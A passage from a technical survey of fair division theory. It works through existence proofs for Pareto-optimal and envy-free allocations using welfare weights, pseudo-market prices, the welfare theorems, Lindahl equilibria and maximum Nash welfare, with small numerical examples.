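A person's excess envy is the sum, over all other people, of the amount by which their envy of that person exceeds ε. The map again pairs weights with the lotteries that maximise the weighted sum. Its new weights are all the lists that put as much weight as the floor allows on the people with the greatest excess envy. Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point, and the lottery at that point is PO because of the floor. Suppose that under this lottery somebody envied somebody else by more than ε.

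1. Only people with the greatest excess envy can have a weight above η. Since η is below $1/n$ and the weights add up to 1, one of these people has a weight of at least $1/n$.
2. Start with this person and keep moving to somebody whom the current person envies by more than ε. There are no cycles, so after at most $n-1$ steps the path reaches somebody with no excess envy, whose weight is η.
3. On a step from $i$ to $h$, an exchange would give $i$ more than ε and cost $h$ at most $M$. It cannot raise the weighted sum, so $w_i < w_h M/\varepsilon$.
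4. Combining the steps, the first person's weight is less than $\eta(M/\varepsilon)^{n-1}$, which is below $1/n$, a contradiction.

If Alice values the two rooms at 2 and 1, Bob values them at 1.5 and 1, and Alice gets the first room with probability $p$, then her envy is $1-2p$ and his is $p - 1/2$. With ε = 0.1, the proof may yield any $p$ from 0.45 to 0.6. As ε shrinks to 0, this range narrows to $p = 1/2$.

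The floor also shrinks with ε. With ten people and ε at a tenth of $M$, it is below one in ten billion. The weights in the proof may therefore approach zero, but the limit is still PO, because the PO set is closed when the feasible set is a polytope and utilities are linear. For any list of positive weights, the maximisers form one of the polytope's finitely many faces, so infinitely many allocations in the sequence lie on the same face. That face is closed, so it contains the limit, and the positive weights that select the face also support the limit.

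The weights that support the limit lottery may differ from the weights in the sequence. In the original two-room example, $p = 0$ maximises the weighted sum for every list of positive weights, so the proof may use weights $(1-\eta, \eta)$ that converge to $(1, 0)$. The limit weights would permit any lottery, but $(1/2, 1/2)$ also supports $p = 0$ and excludes every other lottery. In the three-person cone, the maximisers lie on a different line for each $t$, so a sequence with shrinking $t$ never stays on one face.

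Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova need positive weights for a procedure in which people report their types. The procedure fixes an envy-free allocation of a large economy and the weights that support it. For an actual population, it finds the lotteries that maximise the sum with these weights and selects the one closest to the fixed allocation. Since no weight is zero, the outcome is PO for the reported types in every population. As the population grows and comes to resemble the large economy, envy and the gain from a false report go to zero.

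### An artificial good

Echenique, Miralles and Zhang include reservation utilities in the third part of their theorem. They prove it with market prices, a method that works when everybody likes the same good best and some individually rational allocation gives everyone a positive amount of every good. Usually no good is everybody's favourite, so they add one.

The construction reduces the supply of every real good by a small fraction α and replaces it with an artificial good, supplying α units for each unit that people's caps allow. The artificial good is worth θ per unit to everyone, where θ exceeds the value of any real good. Everyone is then better off with a scaled-down individually rational allocation plus some of the artificial good than with their reservation utility, so the price proof applies and gives a PO and individually rational allocation $x^\alpha$ without justified envy.

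In the original two-room example, suppose θ = 3 and α = 0.1. The supplies are then 0.9 of each room and 0.2 of the artificial good. With equal budgets, the market gives Bob 0.9 of room A and 0.1 of room B, while Alice gets 0.8 of room B and all of the artificial good. Bob's utility is 1.9 and Alice's is 1.4. Neither envies the other, because Alice values Bob's share at 1 and Bob values Alice's at 1.4. This allocation maximises the sum of utilities with equal weights, so it is PO. As α goes to zero, the allocation approaches $p = 0$. Alice, who has no particular preference for room A, now spends her whole budget on the artificial good and leaves room A to Bob.

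In general, a subsequence of the allocations $x^\alpha$ converges to some allocation $x^*$ of the real goods. Suppose that $y$ improved on $x^*$. Then, as in the earlier proof that the PO set is closed for linear utilities, $x^\alpha + \lambda(y - x^*)$ would improve on $x^\alpha$ for some small $\lambda > 0$, which is impossible. The supplies now vary with $\alpha$, but $y$ and $x^*$ use up the same supplies, so adding $\lambda(y - x^*)$ to $x^\alpha$ does not change the total amounts.

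Individual rationality also carries over to the limit. As in the covering argument, fairness weakens slightly, and $x^*$ has no *strong* justified envy.

### What the proofs assume

The two floor proofs work only if shares can be exchanged freely. The artificial-good proof rules out justified envy by comparing what people can afford, without exchanging shares, so it can accommodate unequal claims. However, it covers only a cap on each person's total, not quotas or complicated bundles.

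| Proof | What people can receive | Utilities | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and Tao | a finite list of allocations, closed under exchanges | any values for definite shares, expected utility for lotteries | PO | envy-free |
| Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova | bundles that use the same resources for everyone | expected utility | PO | envy-free |
| Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, part 3 | amounts or chances, with a cap on each person's total | linear | PO and individually rational | no strong justified envy |
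| Vakarova | lotteries over any compact set of allocations, closed under exchanges | concave | weak PO | envy-free |

With divisible goods there are infinitely many allocations, and $\rho$ may be zero. Suppose Alice values flour and fuel at 1 each, while Bob values flour at 1 and fuel at 2. Alice has 0.59 of the flour and 0.4 of the fuel, and Bob has the rest. If they swapped bundles, Alice would gain 0.02 and Bob would lose 0.22. If Alice starts with almost 0.01 more of the flour, her gain from the swap is nearly zero but Bob's loss is still about 0.2, so the ratio of her gain to his loss can be arbitrarily small. Cole and Tao say this is why their proof does not carry over to divisible goods.

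The difficulty disappears when utilities are linear, because every division of the flour and fuel then gives the same expected utilities as a lottery over the finitely many ways to give each good whole to one person. This equivalence no longer holds if utilities are concave but not linear.

### Concave utilities

The fixed-point step with a threshold ε still works for concave utilities, because the maximisers of a weighted sum still form a convex set and the comparisons involve only complete exchanges of shares. So if the feasible set is compact, convex and closed under exchanges, then for every ε > 0 there is a PO allocation in which nobody envies anybody by more than ε. The proof breaks down in the limit ε → 0.

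Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol divide one sack of flour and one can of fuel. Alice's utility is $\sqrt{\text{flour} \times \text{fuel}}$, Bob's is his amount of flour, and Carol's is her amount of fuel. Suppose also that Alice gets a small amount δ of the flour and all the fuel, Bob gets the rest of the flour, and Carol gets nothing. This allocation is PO because Bob can keep his $1-\delta$ of the flour only if Alice has at most δ, and she then needs all the fuel to keep her utility of $\sqrt{\delta}$.

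In the limit as δ goes to zero, Alice has all the fuel and no flour. Her utility is zero with or without the fuel, so giving it to Carol would make Carol better off and no one worse off. The limit is therefore not PO, but it is weakly PO because Bob has all the flour.

| Alice's flour | Alice's utility with all the fuel | Alice's utility with half the fuel | PO when she has all the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
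| 0.04 | 0.2 | about 0.141 | yes |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | about 0.007 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The change from $x$ to $y$, which passes the fuel to Carol, costs Alice nothing at the limit but something at every allocation before it. With linear utilities, a change costs the same wherever one starts. The step $x^\alpha + \lambda(y - x^*)$ in the artificial-good proof fails for the same reason. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang apply the artificial good to some nonlinear utilities too, those that are quasi-concave and change at a bounded rate, but then conclude only weak PO. (Replacing the square root with flour × fuel / (flour + fuel) gives an example that meets these conditions.)

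The example shows that the limit argument fails, but a fair and PO allocation still exists there, in which Alice gets a third of each good, Bob gets the rest of the flour and Carol gets the rest of the fuel. More generally, when each person receives one object and has a concave utility function over their chances of getting each object, the price proof of Becker and colleagues gives an assignment that is both PO and envy-free.

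### When exact fairness is impossible

When preferences are not given by utility functions, fairness and strong Pareto optimality can conflict. Becker and colleagues give an example in which three people each receive one of the objects $a$, $b$ and $c$. As in the earlier four-person example, each person prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better object when one object is drawn from each. Alice and Bob prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. Carol prefers $b$ to $a$ and $a$ to $c$ but is indifferent between $b$ and $c$, so her preferences are not transitive.

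Suppose an assignment were both PO and envy-free, and let Carol's chances of the three objects be $a$, $b$ and $c$.

1. Her lottery must not lose to anybody's. Compare it with all three people's lotteries and add up the differences between her chances of winning and of losing. The three lotteries together contain each object once. Against the three objects, $b$ wins once, $a$ wins once and loses once, and $c$ loses once. The total is therefore $b - c$, so $b \ge c$.
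2. If $a$ were positive, Carol would be better off with a little more of $b$ and a little less of $a$. Whoever holds some $b$ would gladly make that trade, so PO requires $a = 0$.
3. All lotteries over $b$ and $c$ tie for Carol, while Alice and Bob prefer $b$. PO therefore requires that Carol gives up any chance of $b$ and gets $c$ for certain, which contradicts $b \ge c$.

PO is still possible if we allow a little envy. Becker and colleagues prove that, for all preferences in which the advantage of one lottery over another is linear in the probabilities of each, and for every α > 0, there is a PO assignment in which nobody's envy exceeds α. They use a floor like Cole and Tao's, with $\rho$ equal to the smaller of 1/2 and α divided by the largest possible advantage. In the example, Carol's envy is the probability that a draw from Alice's lottery beats a draw from her own, minus the probability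 that it loses.

| Alice's and Bob's chances of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Carol's chances of $a$, $b$, $c$ | PO | Carol's envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495, 0.2625, 0.2425 | 0.01, 0.475, 0.515 | yes | 0.02 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | no, only weakly | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | yes | 0.5 |

The first assignment maximises a weighted sum in which Carol's weight is about 25 times Alice's or Bob's. As her chance of $a$ shrinks, this factor grows without limit and the assignments approach the one in the second row, where nobody envies anybody. There, Carol's lottery ties with every other lottery, so Alice and Bob can take her chance of $b$ without making her worse off by her own comparison. This gives the assignment in the third row, where she envies them both.

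## Existence proofs that use market prices

An older way to find a fair and efficient allocation is to give people incomes and let them buy their shares. The incomes can be artificial, such as tokens that are worthless after the purchases. One can then prove that the allocation is efficient and fair by comparing what shares cost, without weighing one person's utility against another's.

### Equal incomes

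Suppose every good has a price and each person $i$ has an income $m_i$. We write $\pi$ for the list of prices, since $p$ already stands for Alice's chance of room A, so the share $x_i$ costs $\pi \cdot x_i$. A *competitive equilibrium* consists of prices $\pi$ and an allocation $x$ in which each person can afford their share and prefers no other share they could afford. Because $x$ is an allocation, the shares add up to exactly the available stock.

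If everybody has the same income and faces the same limits on holdings, nobody envies anybody. Alice could have bought Bob's share with her income, but she chose her own. The argument depends little on the form of preferences, and Becker and colleagues use it even for people whose preferences are not transitive.

### Two versions of the first welfare theorem

The *first welfare theorem* is the claim that competitive equilibria are efficient. With no assumption about satiation, it delivers weak Pareto optimality.

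**Every competitive equilibrium allocation is weakly PO.**

Suppose that some feasible $y$ made everyone strictly better off than at the equilibrium $x$. Nobody could have afforded their share in $y$, or they would have bought it, so $\pi \cdot y_i > m_i \ge \pi \cdot x_i$ for every person $i$. Summing these inequalities shows that $y$ costs more than $x$. But $x$ and $y$ use the same stock, so they cost the same, which is a contradiction.

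**If everyone's preferences are also locally nonsatiated, every competitive equilibrium allocation is PO.**

Now suppose only that $y$ makes somebody better off than at $x$ and nobody worse off.

1. For anyone who gains, $\pi \cdot y_i > m_i \ge \pi \cdot x_i$, as before.
2. For anyone who is exactly as well off, $\pi \cdot y_i \ge \pi \cdot x_i$. If $y_i$ cost less than $m_i$, local nonsatiation would give a share very close to $y_i$ that is better than $y_i$ and still affordable. This share would also be better than $x_i$, which is impossible in equilibrium. So $y_i$ costs at least $m_i$.
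3. Adding up, $y$ again costs more than $x$, a contradiction.

The two versions differ at step 2, where Border invokes local nonsatiation. Step 2 applies to nobody if everybody gains. But if somebody is indifferent and satiated, their share in $y$ may be cheaper than their share in $x$, and the saving may pay for another person's gain.

### The coin toss as a market outcome

This happens in the two-room example. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an income of 1, room A costs 2 and room B is free. Bob wants as much of room A as possible, and he can afford a 50% chance of it. Alice values the rooms equally, so every share is a best choice for her, and she may also buy a 50% chance of room A. Each of them then holds half of each room. This equilibrium is the fair coin toss, which is only weakly PO.

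Alice could have had room B at a price of 0. If she switches to it and Bob takes room A, her share costs 1 less and his costs 1 more. The total cost stays at 2, so the proof of PO does not reach a contradiction.

If room A costs 1 instead, Bob can buy it with probability 1 and Alice gets room B, so $p=0$. Any price $c$ with $1 \le c \le 2$ also works. Bob then buys a $1/c$ chance of room A, and Alice can afford the rest.

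| Price of room A | Bob's chance of A | Alice's chance of A | What Alice spends | PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | no |

Equal incomes therefore support every envy-free lottery, from $p=0$ to $p=1/2$.

### The cheapest-share rule

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, introduced this kind of artificial market for assigning people to jobs, committees or student houses when the organiser rules out payments. Their interest came partly from Harvard College, which in 1977 began to fill its houses by giving priority to first choices. Students had a reason not to list their true favourite if they expected many others to list it. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's procedure, people report their utilities and the organiser simulates the market.

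An example from Hylland and Zeckhauser shows how such a market can improve on a simple lottery. Two people value jobs A, B and C at 100, 10 and 0, and a third values them at 100, 80 and 0. If they choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of every job, and the expected utilities are 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. All three would do better if the third person took job B and the others tossed a coin for job A, which gives 50, 50 and 80. Yet every assignment that the random order can produce is PO once the draw is over. Hylland and Zeckhauser call this *ex post* optimality and aim for the stronger *ex ante* kind, which applies to the lotteries themselves and is what PO means for lotteries throughout. A market with incomes of 1 produces the better lottery at prices 2, 1 and 0, because the third person spends their whole income on job B and each of the others buys half a chance of job A.

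None of these people is satiated, so the first welfare theorem is enough. For satiated people, Hylland and Zeckhauser add the rule that anyone with several best affordable shares takes the cheapest. PO depends on this rule, although Tröbst and Vazirani call it a technical subtlety. The rule repairs step 2 because if $y_i$ were exactly as good as $x_i$ and cost less, person $i$ could afford $y_i$, and the rule would have excluded $x_i$. So $\pi \cdot y_i \ge \pi \cdot x_i$, and the proof does not need local nonsatiation.

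In the two-room example, the rule makes Alice take room B whenever it is cheaper. If room A's price were 2, half of it would then remain unsold, so the price has to fall until Bob can afford all of it. With expected utility, the rule affects only satiated people. Anyone else who could get an equally good share for less could mix in a little of a better one and gain, so their original choice was not optimal. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that an equilibrium with this rule always exists, and later works such as *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) include the rule in their definition of equilibrium.

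The rule is not enough when preferences are intransitive. Among the three people from the last section, Carol prefers $b$ to $a$ and $a$ to $c$ but is indifferent between $b$ and $c$. Becker and colleagues give each person an income of 1/3 and set the prices of $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 5/9, 2/9 and 0. Carol's cheapest best share is half of $b$ and half of $c$, which costs 1/9. By her own comparison, she would be no worse off with $c$ for certain, which costs nothing, and the 1/9 saved is exactly what Alice and Bob need to exchange their chances of $c$ for chances of $b$. The rule doesn't make Carol choose $c$, because she can afford some of $a$, which she prefers to $c$, so $c$ is not among her best affordable shares. With transitive preferences this can't happen, because a share that ties with a best share is itself a best share.

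Quotas cause the same kind of problem. *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* (Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, 2019) studies markets that also put a price on each constraint. Some equilibria in these markets are better than others for some people and worse for nobody, like the first and last rows of the table above. The paper proves that an equilibrium with the cheapest-share property exists under convexity conditions on preferences, and that it is PO among the allocations that meet the constraints.

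### Incomes that depend on prices

Equal incomes may not give people the minimum utility they have a claim to. If the claim comes from ownership, people could be allowed to sell what they own and spend the proceeds, but then an equilibrium may not exist, as Hylland and Zeckhauser knew. For example, no equilibrium exists when there are one room of type A and two of type B, everyone must have a room, and Alice, Bob and Carol each own a one-third chance of the A room and a two-thirds chance of a B room, if Alice and Bob prefer A and Carol prefers B.

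- If room A costs no more than a room B, Alice and Bob can both afford it for certain, and both want it.
- If room A costs more, Carol takes a room B. Alice and Bob can each afford exactly the one-third chance of room A that they started with, so a third of room A is left over.

The second theorem of Echenique, Miralles and Zhang uses incomes that change with the prices in a different way. For given prices, let $e_i(u)$ be the lowest cost of a share that gives person $i$ a utility of at least $u$. Let $r_i$ be $i$'s reservation utility and $v_i$ the utility at which $i$ is satiated. Person $i$'s income is the median, or middle value, of three amounts:

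$$m_i = \text{median}\,\{\, e_i(r_i),\; m,\; e_i(v_i) \,\}.$$

Here $m$ is a common income, set so that all the incomes add up to the value of the stock. Since satiation costs at least as much as the reservation utility, the median is $m$ unless $m$ is too small to pay for the reservation utility or more than satiation costs. (If the whole stock is worth more than it costs to satiate everybody, each person gets the cost of satiation and an equal part of the remainder.)

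For example, suppose again that there is one room A and two rooms B. Alice values every room at 1, while Bob and Carol value room A at 2 and a room B at 1. Alice and Carol have reservation utilities of 1, and Bob has a guarantee worth 1.6. Room A costs 10 and the rooms B are free.

| Person | Cost of reservation utility | Common income | Cost of satiation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
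| Bob | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Carol | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

Bob buys a 0.6 chance of room A, Carol buys the remaining 0.4, and Alice takes a room B. Carol envies Bob, but he would get a utility of only 1.4 from her share, so her envy is not justified.

An equilibrium with these incomes always has three properties.

**Participation.** Nobody's income is below the cost of their reservation utility.

**No justified envy.** If $i$ envies $j$, then $i$ is not satiated and $j$ has the larger income. An unsatiated person's income is at least $m$, so $j$'s income is above $m$. This happens only if $j$ needs that income to reach the reservation utility $r_j$. Person $i$'s share costs less than $j$'s income, so it would leave $j$ below $r_j$.

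**Pareto optimality.** A satiated person has just enough income to reach satiation, so no equally good share costs less than their income. The same holds for an unsatiated person, because they could buy something better with any money left over. Step 2 requires this inequality. Setting incomes by the median therefore ensures that the cheapest-share rule holds.

The utilities need only be *quasi-concave*, meaning that a mixture of two shares is at least as good as the worse of them. The covering argument needed concave utilities because it added them up. Here each person compares only their own shares, so the units of utility don't matter.

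To prove that an equilibrium exists, Echenique, Miralles and Zhang apply Kakutani's theorem to a map that takes prices to the choices people make at them, and choices to the prices that maximize the value of excess demand. At a fixed point there is no excess demand. If there were, it would have a positive value at the maximizing prices, which is impossible because people spend no more than their incomes, and these add up to the value of the stock.

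The map has to use a weakened form of choice, however, in which a person's share is only at least as good as every share that costs strictly *less* than their income. The result is a *quasi-equilibrium*. Somebody with no income can find nothing cheaper than free, so in a quasi-equilibrium they might hold a free room B although they would rather have a free room C. The theorem therefore assumes one of three conditions, each of which ensures that a person with no income has no choice to make:

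- every person's cap is larger than the whole stock;
- a share is worth more than nothing only if it contains some of every good, and everyone's reservation utility is above that of having nothing;
- everyone has the same favourite good, and some individually rational allocation gives everyone a positive amount of every good.

Under the first condition, the caps never matter, and weak PO and PO coincide. Allocating rooms and school places requires the third condition, usually along with the artificial good from the last section.

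### Prices for a given efficient allocation

Conversely, the *second welfare theorem* starts from an efficient allocation and shows that there are prices that support it. *The Second Welfare Theorem* (Border, 2001) assumes convex, continuous and locally nonsatiated preferences. Without production, the proof goes as follows.

1. Let $P_i$ be the set of shares that person $i$ strictly prefers to $x_i$, and let $S$ be the set of totals that arise from adding up one share from each $P_i$. The stock is not in $S$, because otherwise one could divide it so that everyone gains. This step needs only weak PO.
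2. $S$ is convex, so the separating hyperplane theorem gives prices at which every total in $S$ costs at least as much as the stock.
3. By local nonsatiation, there are preferred shares as close as we like to each $x_j$. Take a share $z_i$ from $P_i$ and shares very close to $x_j$ for everyone else. Their total costs at least as much as the stock, so $z_i$ costs at least as much as $x_i$.

Each person's share is then the cheapest way to be at least as well off. If each person $i$ could also hold something cheaper than $x_i$, then $x_i$ is their best affordable share, and the prices give a true equilibrium. The proof cannot begin without local nonsatiation. In the two-room example, Alice prefers no other share to her own, so $P_1$ is empty, and so is $S$.

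The earlier example from Che and colleagues, where person 1 wants only good 1 and person 2's utility is the square root of their amount of good 1, plus their amount of good 2, shows that prices can support allocations that are not PO. Suppose again that person 1 has all of good 1, but that good 2 can be split in any way. If good 1 has a price of 1 and good 2 a price of 0, any bundle that person 1 prefers costs more than their current one, and person 2's bundle costs 0, so no bundle costs less. These prices therefore support every one of these allocations in the sense of step 3, although only the one that gives person 2 all of good 2 is PO. Even that one is not a true equilibrium. If good 2 were free, person 2 would want more of it, and at any positive price they would sell a little of it to buy some good 1, because the first small amount of good 1 is worth far more to them.

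*On the fundamental theorems of general equilibrium* (Maskin and Roberts, 2007) gives a proof that does not use a separating hyperplane. Let each person's income equal the cost of their target share $x_i$ at any prices, and suppose that some equilibrium exists with these incomes. Everyone can afford their target share, so nobody is worse off in equilibrium than at the target. Since the target is PO, nobody is better off either. Each person's target share is therefore also among the best they can afford at the equilibrium prices, so the target is itself an equilibrium. Convexity is needed only to ensure that some equilibrium exists.

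This argument requires the target to be PO, while the separation argument requires it only to be weakly PO. Maskin and Roberts assume that people always want more of everything, which makes the two conditions equivalent. Without that assumption, the argument can fail for a weakly PO target. For example, if the target is the fair coin toss and both rooms cost 1, Alice and Bob can each afford either room. It is then an equilibrium for Bob to take room A and Alice room B, but this is not the target, and Bob is better off than he would be under the target.

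Without convex preferences, prices may support an efficient allocation only in a local sense. Suppose there are two units each of flour and fuel. Eve's utility is the smaller of her two amounts, and Dan's is the sum of the squares of his, so he likes to specialise. If each has one unit of both goods, the allocation is PO, because Eve would be worse off with less of either good. But no prices make it Dan's best choice. At equal prices he could trade all his fuel for flour and raise his utility from 2 to 4. The first-order condition for a best choice still holds at equal prices, where trading 0.01 units of one good for the other raises his utility by only 0.0002.

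Florenzano, Gourdel and Jofré (2006), in *Supporting weakly Pareto optimal allocations in infinite dimensional nonconvex economies*, prove that supporting prices exist for weakly Pareto optimal allocations, even with infinitely many goods and preferences that are neither complete nor transitive. The optimality can be local, meaning that no nearby allocation makes everyone better off. They assume that, near each person's share, adding a small bundle in the proportions of the total stock is an improvement, and remains one after small losses of other goods. When preferences and production are convex, their condition on prices reduces to the exact condition that each person's share is the cheapest among those at least as good.

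### Negishi's search over welfare weights

Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that one can find an equilibrium by searching over welfare weights. For each list of weights, one maximises the weighted sum of utilities subject to the supply constraints. The multiplier on each good's constraint measures how much the maximum would rise with a little more of that good, and serves as its price. An equilibrium is found when the weights make each person's share cost exactly that person's income.

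Suppose Alice owns a sack of flour and Bob a can of fuel. Alice's utility is $\tfrac12 \log(\text{flour}) + \tfrac12 \log(\text{fuel})$, and Bob's is $\tfrac14 \log(\text{flour}) + \tfrac34 \log(\text{fuel})$. If the goods are divided to maximize the weighted sum of these utilities, with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ that add up to 1, the price of the flour is $\tfrac12 w_A + \tfrac14 w_B$, and each person's share costs exactly their weight. At equal weights, Alice's share costs 0.5 but her flour is worth only 0.375, so her weight is too high. At $w_A = 1/3$, her share costs 1/3, which is what her flour is worth, and she gets half the flour and a quarter of the fuel.

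In equilibrium, each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, as *Yquilibrium* (2023) and *The Economy's Potential* (2022) both derive. In the example, Alice's marginal utility of income is 3, so her weight is 1/3. Another euro adds little to a rich person's utility, so a rich person has a large weight. This has made the method controversial in climate economics, where models of several world regions often use Negishi weights. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) attributes their appeal to computational convenience, since a single maximisation yields the competitive equilibrium.

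The allocation found by the search is PO if all the final weights are positive. Border's notes prove that they are positive when the allocation is PO, everybody has some of every good and everybody always wants more. If person $k$ had a weight of zero, giving $k$'s share to someone else would raise the weighted sum. This step can fail when the other person can't use $k$'s share, as when Alice already has a room. The covering argument of Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, which they say Negishi's approach inspired, has the same weakness. They use it to find weights at which there is no justified envy, instead of weights at which budgets balance.

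### Personal prices for whole lotteries

Prices for single goods don't work when chances that look feasible for each person separately are impossible to provide together. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova therefore treat the lottery over whole allocations as a public good, like street lighting, which everybody consumes in the same amount. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, which takes its name from the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, everybody buys the same lottery but each person pays their own prices. Let $\pi_{ik}$ be person $i$'s price for definite allocation $k$. A lottery $q$ is an equilibrium if

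- for each person, $q$ is the best lottery they can afford, and the cheapest of the best;
- no other lottery would bring in more money in total, summed over everybody's payments.

**Every PO lottery is a Lindahl equilibrium for some personal prices and incomes.**

A Pareto-optimal lottery $q$ over finitely many allocations maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, with positive weights $w_i$. Let person $i$'s price for allocation $k$ be $\pi_{ik} = w_i u_i(k)$, and let $i$'s income be the cost of $q$ at these prices. The cost of any lottery to $i$ is then $w_i$ times $i$'s expected utility from it, so a lottery that $i$ prefers to $q$ costs more than $i$'s income, and one that $i$ likes as much as $q$ costs exactly that income. The total payment for a lottery is the weighted sum of expected utilities, so $q$ maximises the total payment.

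In the two-room example with $p=0$ and weights of 1, Alice faces a price of 1 for either assignment and has an income of 1. Bob faces a price of 2 for the assignment that gives him room A and 1 for the other, and has an income of 2. Total revenue is 3 for the assignment with Bob in room A and 2 for the other.

The cheapest-share rule matters here too. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an income of 1, and each faces a price of 2 for the assignment that gives them room A and a price of 0 for the other. Either assignment then brings in a total of 2. Bob prefers room A, and the best he can afford is an even chance of each assignment. Alice is indifferent among all lotteries, so without the rule this coin toss would be an equilibrium. With the rule, she chooses the assignment that is free to her, in which Bob gets room A.

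Equal incomes no longer prevent envy, because Alice's price for an assignment does not determine what Bob pays for his part in it. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova obtain an envy-free lottery from their fixed-point argument by putting a lower bound on the weights, and add the prices afterwards. They also describe work by Gul and Pesendorfer (2026) on Lindahl equilibria for collective choices in general, which characterises the equilibrium utilities as solutions of a weighted bargaining problem.

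## Existence with indivisible goods

If no good can be split and lotteries are excluded, there are only finitely many allocations, and at least one of them is always PO. Starting from any allocation, we can repeatedly move to another that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, as long as one exists. Each move raises the sum of utilities, so no allocation repeats. Since there are finitely many allocations, the moves must end, and the last allocation is PO because no such improvement remains. This holds for any utility functions.

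When goods are indivisible, there may be no allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free. If two people want the only good and lotteries are not allowed, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. Existence theorems therefore combine Pareto optimality with a fairness condition weaker than envy-freeness.

### Allocations that weighted sums miss

Suppose Alice values two goods at 3 and 1, and Bob values them at 4 and 1. There are four definite allocations.

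| Alice gets | Bob gets | Utilities | Weights (Alice, Bob) that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| both goods | nothing | (4, 0) | (2, 1) |
| the first good | the second good | (3, 1) | none |
| the second good | the first good | (1, 4) | (6, 5) |
| nothing | both goods | (0, 5) | (1, 2) |

All four are PO, because Bob's utility rises whenever Alice's falls. But no weighted sum with non-negative weights, not both zero, is maximised at (3, 1). For (3, 1) to score at least as high as (4, 0), the weights must satisfy $w_B \ge w_A$, and for it to score at least as high as (1, 4), they must satisfy $2w_A \ge 3w_B$. Non-negative weights meet both conditions only if both are zero. The earlier theorem that every weakly PO profile maximises some weighted sum does not apply, because the utility possibility set consists of four separate points and so is not convex.

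If the goods could be split, (3, 1) would be wasteful. Bob could get a third of the first good, and Alice could get the rest of it and all of the second. Her utility would still be $2 + 1 = 3$, and his would rise from 1 to 4/3. A lottery gives the same expected utilities: Alice always gets the second good, and gets the first with probability 2/3.

A definite allocation is *fractionally Pareto optimal* (fPO) if no lottery over definite allocations makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Every fPO allocation is PO, but (3, 1) is PO without being fPO. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) uses the following characterisation.

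**A definite allocation is fPO exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights.**

This follows from the duality argument for lotteries, since a definite allocation is a lottery with a single outcome.

### Envy up to one good

An allocation is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) if, whenever $i$ envies $j$, removing some good from $j$'s bundle would end the envy. It is *envy-free up to any good* (EFX) if the envy would end whichever good were removed. Suppose Alice values her own bundle at 4, and Bob holds three goods that she values at 3, 3 and 1. Removing a good she values at 3 leaves Bob with a bundle worth 4 to her, so EF1 holds. Removing the good she values at 1 leaves a bundle worth 6, so EFX fails.

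EF1 is easy to achieve on its own if utilities are *additive*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a draft in which people take turns picking their favourite remaining good. From $i$'s first pick onward, $i$ likes each good $i$ picks at least as much as the good $j$ picks next. So $i$ can envy $j$ only because of a good that $j$ picked before $i$'s first turn, and there is at most one such good.

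The draft can produce an allocation that is not even weakly PO. Suppose Alice values four goods at 3, 2, 2 and 2, and Bob values them at 5, 1, 1 and 1. If Alice picks first, she takes the first good, and each ends up with two goods, giving Alice a utility of 5 and Bob a utility of 2. Giving Bob the first good and Alice the other three would raise her utility to 6 and his to 5.

### Maximising the product of utilities

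Caragiannis and colleagues showed how to get both properties at once.

**If utilities are additive and some allocation gives everybody positive utility, every allocation that maximises the product of utilities is PO and EF1.**

An allocation $x$ that maximises the product is PO, because a change that benefits somebody and hurts nobody would raise the product. To prove EF1, suppose that $i$ would still envy $j$ no matter which one good we removed from $x_j$. Among the goods in $x_j$ that $i$ values, choose the good $g$ with the smallest ratio $u_j(g)/u_i(g)$. Giving $g$ to $i$ would raise the product, for the following reasons.

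1. The smallest ratio is at most the ratio for the whole bundle, so $u_j(g)/u_i(g) \le u_j(x_j)/u_i(x_j)$.
2. Since $i$ envies $j$ even without $g$, we have $u_i(x_i) + u_i(g) < u_i(x_j)$.
3. Multiplying the two inequalities gives $u_j(g)\,[u_i(x_i) + u_i(g)] < u_i(g)\,u_j(x_j)$.
4. After the transfer, the product of the two utilities is
$$[u_i(x_i)+u_i(g)]\,[u_j(x_j)-u_j(g)] = u_i(x_i)\,u_j(x_j) + u_i(g)\,u_j(x_j) - u_j(g)\,[u_i(x_i)+u_i(g)],$$
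which by step 3 is larger than $u_i(x_i)\,u_j(x_j)$.

Nobody else's utility changes, so $x$ did not maximise the product, a contradiction.

In the draft example, suppose Bob has the first three goods and Alice has the last. Alice's utility is 2 and Bob's is 7, so the product is 14. Alice would envy Bob even if he lost the first good, because the other two are worth 4 to her and her own is worth 2. The ratio of Bob's value to Alice's is 5/3 for the first good and 1/2 for each of the others. Giving Alice the second good, which has the lower ratio, changes the utilities to 4 for Alice and 6 for Bob and raises the product to 24. The maximum product is 30, when Bob has only the first good.

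Multiplying Bob's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the method does not depend on anybody's unit of utility. Maximising the sum of utilities or the smallest utility instead can violate EF1. Caragiannis and colleagues found an example in which maximising the sum among only the EF1 allocations gives a result that is not PO.

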